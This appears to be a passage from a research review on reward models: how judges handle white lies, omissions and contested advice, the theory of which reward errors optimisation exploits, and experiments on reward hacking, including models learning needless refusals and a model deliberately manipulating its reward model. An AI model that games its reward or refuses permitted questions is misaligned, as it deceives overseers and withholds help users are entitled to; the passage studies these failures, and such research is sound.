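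#### White lies

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand white lies in 100 invented conversations. In a typical case, someone declines an invitation by falsely claiming to have a dinner reservation. People and models answered questions about whether the statement was true and why the speaker made it, among other things. People scored above 85% on every type of question, although only 12 took part. None of the nine models got both the falsity and the motive right in more than half of the cases.

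The models did much worse when the conversation never stated the truth. DeepSeek-V3 correctly judged whether the statement was true 79% of the time when another remark directly contradicted it, but only 35% of the time when readers had to infer the lie from the motive. Its accuracy in explaining the motive fell from 75% on multiple-choice questions to about 30% when it answered in its own words. Newer models have replaced all nine, so these scores are probably out of date, but the method is still useful. It tests whether a judge has the information it needs for a verdict, not whether it classifies a white lie as a lie. A judge could recognize both the falsehood and the kind motive and still be stricter or more lenient than people.

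A network may also represent distinctions that don't affect its verdicts. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) separated white lies, malicious lies and lies of omission using directions in a small Llama model's activations.

#### Omissions

People and AI judges differ most clearly over what a text leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI-written summaries of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each an accurate note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact from the consultation, such as an examination finding, and in the rest it was an added or altered statement. The researchers gave judges the consultation transcript and checked how often they scored the flawed note lower.

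Across eight judge setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.50 is chance. In a separate experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. Rewording the instructions, taking votes among judges and optimising the prompt automatically changed how readily the judges flagged a problem but did not make them much better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones.

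The judge performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 37% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. A more cautious version flagged 25% of notes with omissions and 3% of complete ones. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to respond to, so the judge needs a list of facts to check for.

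Nobody in these consultations was trying to deceive anyone, so the experiment does not measure judgments of honesty. But a judge has to notice an omission before it can decide whether it is dishonest. A judge with access to the car's repair history might fail to notice that the seller never mentioned the crash, and so score his answer as highly as full disclosure. The error would look like a misplaced boundary for honesty, but it would happen because the judge missed the omission.

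#### Misleading truths and overstatement

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares people's verdicts with an AI judge's on paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as the car seller does. In a study with 300 people, 92% of individual verdicts on paltering agreed with the judge's. But participants read the judge's reasoning first, so the figure measures how often they accepted that reasoning, not how often they would have reached the same verdict on their own. The researchers showed them the reasoning because people find some subtle forms of misleading language hard to detect consistently. The judge may well be right when it points out something people missed, but this kind of agreement can't show that people and the judge draw the boundary of paltering in the same place.

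A learned judge can also be stricter than people about claims that go slightly beyond the evidence. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator labelled 102 claims, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator had accepted as supported. The researchers attribute this to the model treating overstatement more strictly. The study's two annotators agreed on 88% of the claims they both labelled, so this disagreement is not far outside the human range. An equally strict reward model would favour cautious wording that many people consider unnecessary.

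### Contested advice

Honesty and helpfulness sometimes conflict in small ways, as when someone rounds the time or leaves out a detail. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, found that training on human preferences improved both honesty and helpfulness in the models they tested. Judging helpfulness is harder when people want different things. If a user asks for something to write in a mother's birthday card, one annotator may prefer a poem and another a single warm sentence. If each annotator still had the same preference a month later, their disagreement would reflect a stable difference in taste rather than carelessness.

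Such disagreements are easy to observe in moral advice. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with an average of about 32 verdicts on each. In one, a person asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate studies. Some readers say family comes first, while others say the person's own children have a stronger claim. The researchers rewrote the dilemmas to make them harder for models to recognise, then asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given.

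One study measured the difference between the share of people who judged a behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers that did. The difference was small on dilemmas with a strong consensus among people. Where people split nearly evenly, it was about 0.34 for OpenAI's GPT models and 0.30 for a group of models from several developers, and the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time they were asked.

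Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If a model always sides with the majority, its difference from people is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. It picks the more popular verdict in both cases, but its answers in the second case don't reflect how divided people are. On the most divided dilemmas, a coin flip would have matched the human shares better than these models did. The models were too confident, and a test that counted only agreement with the majority would not detect this.

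*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found a separation between agreement and confidence. It sorted verdicts into three groups, counting those between 40% and 60% as ambiguous. The best model's verdict fell in the same group as people's 65% of the time, but models with higher agreement were not necessarily closer to the actual shares of human votes.

People's reasons for their verdicts were also more varied than the models'. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in explanations into 60 types. The ten types that models mentioned most often made up 82% of their mentions, while the ten that people mentioned most often made up 35% of theirs. Reddit commenters are not a representative population, and they can read one another's comments. Still, a judge that considers a narrower range of reasons will probably miss some of the reasons people disagree.

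### How a 55-to-45 split becomes a confident score

Training can make a reward model miss disagreement among annotators even if the underlying network could represent it. Suppose that 55% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B. As explained earlier, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. But developers often ask only one annotator, who might choose A. The training penalty for the pair is then 0.60 at a gap of 0.20 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so training on this label favors a gap larger than 0.20. At a gap of 3, the model predicts that 95% of annotators would choose A. If we tested it on new annotators, 45% of whom choose B, its average penalty would be 1.40, about twice the penalty for giving both answers the same score.

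Similar pairs in the training data can prevent this. If the network treats 100 pairs alike, and annotators choose the first kind of answer in 55 of them, the penalties balance at a gap of 0.20. The result depends on whether the network learns what the pairs have in common or fits each one separately. In the memorisation experiments described earlier, most pairs had low memorisation scores, so the network probably learns from similar pairs in most cases. This works less well for an unusual pair, such as one with an honest answer in an odd style, because few other pairs resemble it.

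Collecting more verdicts doesn't help if the developer records only the majority. If each annotator has a 55% chance of preferring A, a majority prefers A about 59% of the time with five annotators and about 84% of the time with 101. The best-fitting gap with 101 annotators is about 1.7, compared with 0.20 for single verdicts. Recording only the majority discards the size of the split and leaves the reward model more confident than single verdicts would have.

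Even if the gap of 0.20 is correct, a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will choose A every time, as in the jargon example. Predicting the split accurately is therefore a separate problem from deciding how to act on it.

### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest remedy is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose A instead of a single winner. If s is that share, the penalty becomes

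−s · ln sigmoid(gap) − (1 − s) · ln sigmoid(−gap).

With s = 0.55, the penalty is lowest at a gap of 0.20. If the gap is 3, training pushes it back down with a strength of 0.40, whereas a single label for A would push it up with a strength of 0.05.

Soft labels require several verdicts per pair, and a few verdicts give only a rough estimate. With ten annotators, the standard error of a 55% share is about 16 percentage points, so one pair's votes can't distinguish a near-even split from a clear preference. The errors tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, but a developer with a fixed budget has to use a less varied set of pairs to get more verdicts on each.

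#### Prototypes for reward models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF*, made an early attempt to build category structure into a reward model, though their aim was to train it with fewer human comparisons. Their method, Proto-RM, groups the internal representations of responses around prototypes, with separate sets for chosen and rejected responses. It replaces each response's representation with an average of prototypes, weighted towards the closer ones, and a linear layer turns the result into a score. If a response is too far from every prototype, the method creates a new one.

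Proto-RM's improvements over an ordinary reward model were small. On WebGPT, a collection of comparisons between answers to questions, Proto-RM matched people's preferences 60.6% of the time when trained on a fifth of the data. The ordinary model reached 58.4% with the same amount of data and 60.2% with all of it. On comparisons of summaries, Proto-RM reached 68.7% with a fifth of the data, and the ordinary model reached 68.9% with all of it.

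Accuracies this low could mean that the models are poor judges or that people disagree about many of the pairs. If annotators split 55 to 45 on every pair, a perfect reward model would match a single annotator's choice 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested Proto-RM on single labels, so their results don't show whether its scores reflect disagreement among annotators. Averaging over prototypes might help by making the network treat similar pairs alike, but it could also erase a rare exception, as the prototype model did with the remembered example of a misleading truth.

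Proto-RM's categories also differ from those in Rosch's experiments. A response is "chosen" if it was preferred to the other response in its pair, so the same mediocre answer could be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. Learning human-like categories of honesty or harm would require labels for those concepts.

#### Predicting a range of verdicts

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Suppose people rate answers from 1 to 5. Half of them give the car seller's answer a 1 and half give it a 5, while everyone gives a dull but honest answer a 3. Both answers average 3, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. An ordinary reward model that learned the averages would score them the same, but a distributional model could represent the difference.

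If the model describes the ratings of each answer with a bell curve that has mean m and standard deviation d, and treats the ratings as independent, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(mA − mB) / √(dA² + dB²)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A 55% preference for A can come from a mean difference of 0.25 with a combined spread of 2, or from a difference of about 0.013 with a combined spread of 0.1. One comparison between two answers therefore can't reveal whether people hold strong opposing views or hardly care.

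Comparisons with a third answer can reveal that an answer is contested. If almost everyone rates the third answer 1, a contested answer with a mean of 3 and a spread of 2 would beat it about 84% of the time, while an uncontroversial answer with the same mean and almost no spread would beat it nearly always. No single score for the contested answer can fit both this result and an even split against the uncontroversial one. A developer training a distributional model on comparisons should therefore compare each contested answer with several others, or also collect ratings.

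Russo and colleagues tried a related remedy for prompted judges. They counted how often people mentioned each of the 60 values and estimated how these frequencies varied with the topic of a dilemma. Before each verdict, they drew a set of values at random according to those frequencies and told the model to reason from them. One verdict might start from loyalty to family and the next from the welfare of children. They report that this improved alignment with people by 64%. The basic frequencies came from all the human explanations in the dataset, so the method may work less well for a community whose value frequencies haven't been measured.

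A developer who has a range of verdicts still has to choose what to reward. Training on the average would treat the contested answer and the dull one as equally good. Lowering the reward when people disagree would favour answers that offend nobody, including evasive ones. For the seller's answer, one could argue that the buyers who would feel deceived should count for more than everyone else, but the developer can't decide whose judgment matters from the vote shares alone.

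## Which reward errors optimisation exploits, in theory

A reward model that ranks most pairs of responses as people do can still work badly for training. Training moves a model towards the responses that score highest, so a few errors among the top scores can do more damage than many errors elsewhere. Several groups have worked out mathematically which errors matter most, though their assumptions fit some kinds of error much better than others.

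### Why average accuracy is not enough

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible responses to a prompt. The first two have a probability of 0.49 each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and a true quality of 0.4, but a superficial feature raises its score. The judge's scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If a developer samples two different responses, the judge ranks them correctly 92% of the time, yet it gives the worst response the highest score.

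The damage depends on how many samples the developer chooses from. A single sample has an average quality of 0.74. Keeping the highest-scoring of four raises this to 0.84, but keeping the highest-scoring of a hundred lowers it to 0.47, because the third response appears in 87% of batches that large.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed the same problem using average squared error. An error of 1 on a response that the model gives 1% of the time adds 0.01 to this average, and so does an error of 0.1 on every response. Strong selection can make a developer end up with the first kind of error every time, whereas errors of 0.1 can never cost more than 0.2 in quality. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method of choosing among a model's samples loses at least

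¼ × √(C × average squared error),

where C measures how rare the desired responses are. For a single desired response with probability p, C is 1/p. With an average squared error of 0.01, the minimum loss is 0.1 if the desired response has a probability of 1 in 16, and 1 if it has a probability of 1 in 1,600. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, keeping the highest-scoring answer first improved accuracy and then reduced it as the number of samples grew.

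Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee good training either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the model being trained is likely to produce, even if it ranks them all correctly. If the variance of those scores is 1,000 times smaller, the paper's lower bound on training time is ten times higher. In the opening example, the judge that scored the car seller's misleading truth almost as high as full disclosure has this weakness.

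### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalty for departing from the base model is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If response y has probability p(y) before training and q(y) after it, then

KL(q‖p) = sum over all y of q(y) · log[q(y)/p(y)].

KL is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and is otherwise positive. A model that always gives a response with a base probability of 0.02 has a KL of log(50), or about 3.9. Developers look for the q that maximises

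average reward − b · KL(q‖p),

where b sets the strength of the penalty.

The earlier analysis of familiar wording gave the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses, y and z, at the best possible q. In that formula, q(y)/q(z) equals p(y) · exp(r(y)/b) divided by p(z) · exp(r(z)/b), where r is the score. Since this holds for every pair,

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/b) and rescales the results.

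In the three-response example, the worst response's share after training is 4% at b = 0.1, 23% at b = 0.01 and 69% at b = 0.005. Average quality is 0.82, 0.78 and 0.55, so weakening the penalty too far makes the model worse than it was before training. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) shows that selection without training gives the same distribution if a certain kind of random noise is added to the scores before picking the highest and the number of samples is large.

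### Errors weighted by rank

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, used this formula to calculate how much each error costs. They measure true reward by rank, so a response with a true reward of 0.9 is better than 90% of the base model's responses. A faulty judge puts the responses in a different order. If t(u) is the true rank of the response that the judge places at rank u, the average true reward after training is

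(integral of t(u) · exp(u/b) from 0 to 1) / (integral of exp(u/b) from 0 to 1).

The weight on the response at each rank is therefore proportional to exp(u/b). With b = 0.2, the judge's top tenth of responses has about 40% of the total weight, the middle tenth about 4% and the bottom tenth about 0.4%. The KL is the same however the judge orders the responses, so differences in the result come entirely from the errors.

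The table applies the formula to several judges. The base model's average true reward is 0.50.

| Judge | b = 0.2 (KL 0.65) | b = 0.05 (KL 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Order reversed within the worst tenth | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Order reversed within the best tenth | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Best 40% in correct order, the rest reversed | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Best tenth in correct order, the rest reversed | 0.49 | 0.84 |
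| Best and middle tenths swapped | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Best and worst tenths swapped | 0.45 | 0.17 |

At b = 0.2, reversing the order within the best tenth of responses causes 90 times as much loss as reversing it within the worst tenth. Both losses are small, though, because the responses in the best tenth are all good. The large losses come from judges that rank mediocre or bad responses at the top.

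Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward hacking arises mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that a judge that ranks the best responses correctly is good enough for training. The second conclusion depends on strong optimisation. With the milder training in the first column, a judge that ranks only the best tenth of responses correctly does not improve the model.

### What the theorem assumes

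The theorem assumes that true reward is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. This is partly a choice of scale, because any set of qualities can be turned into ranks. But the theorem also assumes that the judge's scores are uniformly distributed, and real scores often aren't. If one response scores far above all the others, it gets much more weight than it would based on its rank alone.

The more restrictive assumption is that the judge's score depends only on true reward, so two equally good responses always get equal scores. This excludes errors caused by style, such as scoring a list above an equally good paragraph, and the bonus for familiar wording discussed earlier. It also excludes errors on unfamiliar input. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features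 dominate the score.

Part of the result holds without this assumption. If responses of different quality share a score, t(u) can stand for their average true reward, and the same weights apply. But ranking the best responses correctly is no longer enough. A judge might order all the excellent answers perfectly and still score some padded, mediocre ones above them, like the third response in the earlier example. To prevent this, a developer has to check which other responses get top scores.

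### Testing the theory with rubrics

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for answering a particular prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller OpenAI model checked each response against them. The reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met.

Initial rubrics often couldn't separate two strong answers. In one medical case, two answers identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers and revised the rubric, adding a criterion that the answer should recommend urgent imaging. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

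The researchers varied the answers that GPT-4.1 compared when revising the rubrics. "Good" answers came from a small Google model, "great" ones from a larger one, and "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. The researchers then used the revised rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model. The table shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences between two strong or two weak answers, and how the trained models did on medical questions. The win rate is against a stronger version of Qwen3-8B, and HealthBench is a medical test with criteria written by experts.

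| Answers used to revise the rubric | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The comparison between one good and one great pair supports the theory best. The rubric from the great pair was more accurate on strong answers and slightly less accurate on weak ones than the rubric from the good pair, and it produced the better model. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial or once-revised rubrics improved and then declined rapidly. With the rubric from four great and diverse pairs, the decline came much later.

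The last two rows fit less well. Adding diversity slightly reduced accuracy on strong answers, yet the trained model improved, so its quality depends on more than that accuracy. The researchers counted ties as errors, so an accuracy of 40.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing, and some of the later gains may come from breaking ties. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, but HealthBench scores also rose, so the gains don't only reflect GPT-4.1's judgments.

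A related experiment shows an error that the theorem excludes. The researchers trained ordinary reward models on pairs of answers to the same medical prompts. Although the larger Google model gave better examples, training on its pairs led to a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 26.8% for pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base itself, and to a lower HealthBench score. The researchers attribute this to the reward model learning superficial features of the Google model's answers.

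### When errors at a category boundary matter

For errors about borderline cases, the theorem implies that the effect depends on where the judge ranks those cases. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers about used cars are misleading truths like the seller's. They belong around rank 0.3, but the judge places them around 0.5 because its boundary for honesty is too wide. With b = 0.2, training still reduces them to about 4% of answers, because full disclosure scores higher, but a correct judge would have reduced them to 1.5%.

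The result is very different if the best response lies just inside the permitted region. Suppose a company wants sunscreen advertisements. A stronger claim makes a better advertisement until it goes beyond the test results and becomes misleading. The base model's advertisements are spread evenly in strength from 0 to 1, and the honest limit is 0.8. A judge that scores stronger claims higher but places the limit at 0.85 is wrong about only 5% of these advertisements, but it scores those 5% highest. After training, such misleading advertisements make up 22% of the output at b = 0.2 and 63% at b = 0.05. A judge that places the limit at 0.75 is also wrong about 5% of the base model's advertisements, but the trained model just writes slightly weaker claims than it would with the correct limit.

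Boundary errors should therefore matter most in tasks such as persuasion, negotiation or satire, where a response gets better the closer it comes to being unacceptable. They should matter less when the best response is also a clear case of honesty.

Random errors are more dangerous than this suggests, because they can lift middling responses to the top. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a judge that scores very good and very bad responses correctly but makes random errors on those in between. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For responses within one standard deviation of the average, the judge adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. More than 99% of the responses that score above 4 are then middling ones with large positive errors. A reward model trained on one annotator's verdict per pair could make such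 errors if it fits the noise in contested cases.

The theorem also describes only where training ends, and middling scores can affect how long it takes to get there. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this in a simplified model of training, in which a response gains ground at a rate of

its current probability × (its reward − the current average reward).

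Suppose the seller's half-truth has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 0.8, full disclosure has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of −1. The half-truth initially gains about 260 times as fast as full disclosure. Shang and colleagues proved that training can stall near such a mediocre response for arbitrarily long if the best response is initially rare enough. Scoring the mediocre response too low can then help, because it lets training move directly to the best one.

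They also used their theory to refine accuracy as a measure of reward models, by ignoring ranking errors when all the worse responses score below the model's average, since training rarely moves towards such responses. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4. Knowing which errors are harmful in theory is therefore not yet enough to predict well which reward model will work best.

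### Kinds of Goodhart's law

These results are all versions of Goodhart's law, often summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional kind, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. If quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread, responses that score 4 points above the mean are, on average, 2 points above the mean in quality. Quality still rises with the score, but more slowly.

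In the extremal kind, selection leads to a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, the measure is a simplification that was accurate enough for ordinary cases, such as a straight line fitted to the rising part of a curve. A reward model that learned "more detail is better" from short answers would fail in this way on very long ones. In the second, the relationship itself may change past some point, just as a wind gauge becomes unreliable above the speeds it was built for. The sunscreen example belongs here, because a stronger claim stops being an improvement once it is no longer honest. A category boundary therefore produces extremal Goodhart effects when scores rise in the direction of the boundary.

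*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart effects, while optimising too hard produces atypical outputs. "Typical" here means something like "usual", which is closer to textual typicality than to category typicality.

The causal kind occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but one does not cause the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

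The adversarial kind of reward error requires another agent with its own goals, such as a trained model that deliberately manipulates the reward model scoring it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and that its findings might not hold for more capable ones.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The regressional kind is worse when very large errors are more common. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare, and Jain and colleagues show that their noisy form of selection then limits the average error in the chosen response to the variance of the errors divided by b. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and b = 0.2, the limit is 1.25. If a developer instead keeps the highest-scoring response, the error grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

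A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors in a score have a heavy enough tail compared with quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top-scoring responses, so higher-scoring responses in that group tend to be worse.

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent this. Suppose a trained model behaves exactly like the base model except that, a fraction 1/t of the time, it gives a response whose score contains an error larger than t. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, and the KL measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model. If the base model produces such errors with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, the KL is about 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.002 at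 t = 10,000. If it produces them with probability exp(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the KL is 0.94 and 1.00 at the same values of t. In the heavy-tailed case, a model can therefore get a high average reward with almost no KL penalty by producing a few extremely overrated responses, while its true quality hardly changes. This result doesn't establish whether training finds such a solution.

If errors are not heavy-tailed and are independent of quality, weakening the penalty leads to ever higher quality, provided quality has no upper limit. Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that real reward models are closer to this case. Scores from two open reward models mostly looked like bell curves, including one model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. When the researchers searched for text with an extreme score, the highest they found was 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. That text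 was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would raise the KL by 13 and the average reward by only 0.02.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality falls when optimisation against a reward model goes too far. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors depend on quality, so the features that inflate a score also make the response worse. If so, which features a reward model wrongly rewards matters more than how often it makes very large errors.

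### Values at the extremes

The idea of extremal Goodhart effects assumes a true goal from which the measure departs. According to one philosophical argument, human values may not supply such a goal in extreme cases. People form their values by judging ordinary situations, and many principles fit those judgments equally well. For example, helping someone might mean making him feel better, or it might mean giving him what he would choose if he were well informed. Finding him a doctor counts as help under both principles. But if a friend keeps him content for forty years by hiding every piece of bad news, that counts as help only under the first. No number of judgments about ordinary situations would resolve this difference. Similarly, the linear and similarity models of lying both rated a flat lie as a good example of a lie, but gave opposite answers about an extremely elaborate fraud.

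The argument has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, people have a view about the extreme case, but the training data fail to capture it. In the stronger form, their concept of help leaves open whether the extreme case counts as help, just as their concept of a vegetable leaves open whether seaweed is one, and asking more annotators would only reveal more disagreement.

The best reply is that nobody has to extrapolate from ordinary cases alone. People can consider the case of the deceived man, and most would probably say that his friend wronged him. If so, their values contained more than their judgments of ordinary cases revealed, and a developer can collect judgments on unusual cases as training moves towards them. Until then, the developer can limit optimisation to the range where people's judgments are reliable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves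 a version of this last point, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information about the true goal a measure is allowed to contain, some such measure improves on the present situation if the system pursuing it is sufficiently constrained. The paper also proves that a sufficiently capable system maximising such a measure will cause a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information.

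The reply is convincing for mild optimisation. With a KL of 2, a model could at most restrict itself to the highest-scoring 14% of the base model's responses, and people can easily judge most of those. With a KL of 10, it could restrict itself to about the top 1 in 22,000, which may include responses unlike anything an annotator has seen. New verdicts would still help if people gave stable answers about such responses. But even in the far more ordinary case of whether Jacob lied to the federal agents, people's answers depended heavily on the options they were offered.

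## Training experiments on where reward hacking arises

Theory can show which of a judge's errors would do damage if a model learned to exploit them, but not which errors models exploit in practice. To learn whether the harmful errors lie at the boundaries of concepts such as harm and help, researchers have to optimise a model against a judge and examine the model's outputs.

### Reward that rises while quality falls

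The best-known early experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

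When the researchers kept the best of n samples, the gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL between the original and the optimised model, then

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 samples, and it is back at its starting value at d = 5. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before quality fell.

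The curve doesn't show which errors caused the fall. Gao and colleagues reason that if the errors were only bell-shaped random noise, the gold score would have kept rising. They expect that most of the decline comes from responses unlike those in the smaller model's training data, but their experiment did not test whether the top-scoring responses were unusual, borderline or neither. In every training pair, the response with the higher gold score was labeled better, so no pair had conflicting labels. Quality can therefore fall even when all the labels come from one consistent standard.

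### Clean and ambiguous safety questions

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether boundaries matter. They trained four Qwen models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Each model learned first from example answers and then by reinforcement learning against an automatic reward. A "clean" version of the experiment used only harmless and dangerous questions, while an "ambiguous" version added questions of low or medium risk to both the training and the test.

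The researchers compared several rewards. An outcome-only reward gave points based on the question's risk label and whether the response contained a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". An answer-aware reward took the smaller point values from the right half of the table, halved them, and added up to 3 points when the response used words from a reference answer. Both also included small adjustments for length and repetition.

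| Question | Outcome-only, refusal | Outcome-only, answer | Answer-aware, refusal | Answer-aware, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

A larger Qwen model then judged whether each response was hacking, such as a needless refusal or a stock reply that ignored the question. Under the outcome-only reward, adding ambiguous questions raised the hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The next table compares this with the effect of a better reward.

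| Model size | Outcome-only, clean | Answer-aware, clean | Answer-aware, with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 15.8% |

For the two smaller models, the better reward cut hacking on clean questions by about 17 percentage points, roughly three times the increase from ambiguous questions, so most of their hacking did not come from borderline cases. The two effects were closer in size for the larger models. At 8 billion parameters, the better reward removed 4.6 points and ambiguous questions added back 5.0.

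The overall rates understate the difference between ambiguous and clean questions, because only 182 of the 512 questions in the ambiguous test were ambiguous. If the hacking rate on the other questions was the same as on clean questions, the smallest model under the outcome-only reward hacked on about 58% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 43% of the clean ones. But with tests of 320 and 512 questions, the overall difference of 5.5 points is only about 1.6 standard errors. Hacking rose in every comparison, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the comparisons share many test questions and so are not independent.

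A high hacking rate doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning caused the hacking, since the model might already have been refusing too often. Yao and colleagues therefore looked at responses that earned more reward than the same model's responses before reinforcement learning. In several of the clean settings, hacking was more common among these than among responses in general. The judge's average quality rating also fell by about 1 point out of 10 for the smallest model under the outcome-only reward. Training seems to have made the model worse while its reward rose.

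### Why ambiguous questions had more hacking

The outcome-only reward gives 2.0 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it, although the reference responses to these questions give an answer followed by a brief safety note. The researchers deliberately put the reward's boundary in the wrong place, and the model learned to exploit this error. This shows that a boundary error can cause hacking, but not that learned judges make such errors or that boundary errors do more damage than errors of the same size elsewhere.

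The answer-aware reward favours answering ambiguous questions, yet the gap between clean and ambiguous versions persisted. One possible reason is that some mistakes lose more points than others. Suppose a model can't tell whether a question is dangerous or ambiguous. After the halving, refusing gains 2.25 points over answering if the question is dangerous and loses 0.35 if it is ambiguous. On these points alone, refusing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of danger is above about 13%. The points for matching the reference answer would raise this threshold, but the example shows that a reward can encourage too many refusals near a boundary even if it favours the right response in every case.

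Yao and colleagues conclude that the extra hacking reflects a failure of reward design and not the difficulty of the questions, but their experiment can't separate the two. The ambiguous version changes both the training questions and the test questions, so the increase could come from what the model learned or from the test questions themselves. Testing both trained models on both sets of questions would help distinguish these explanations.

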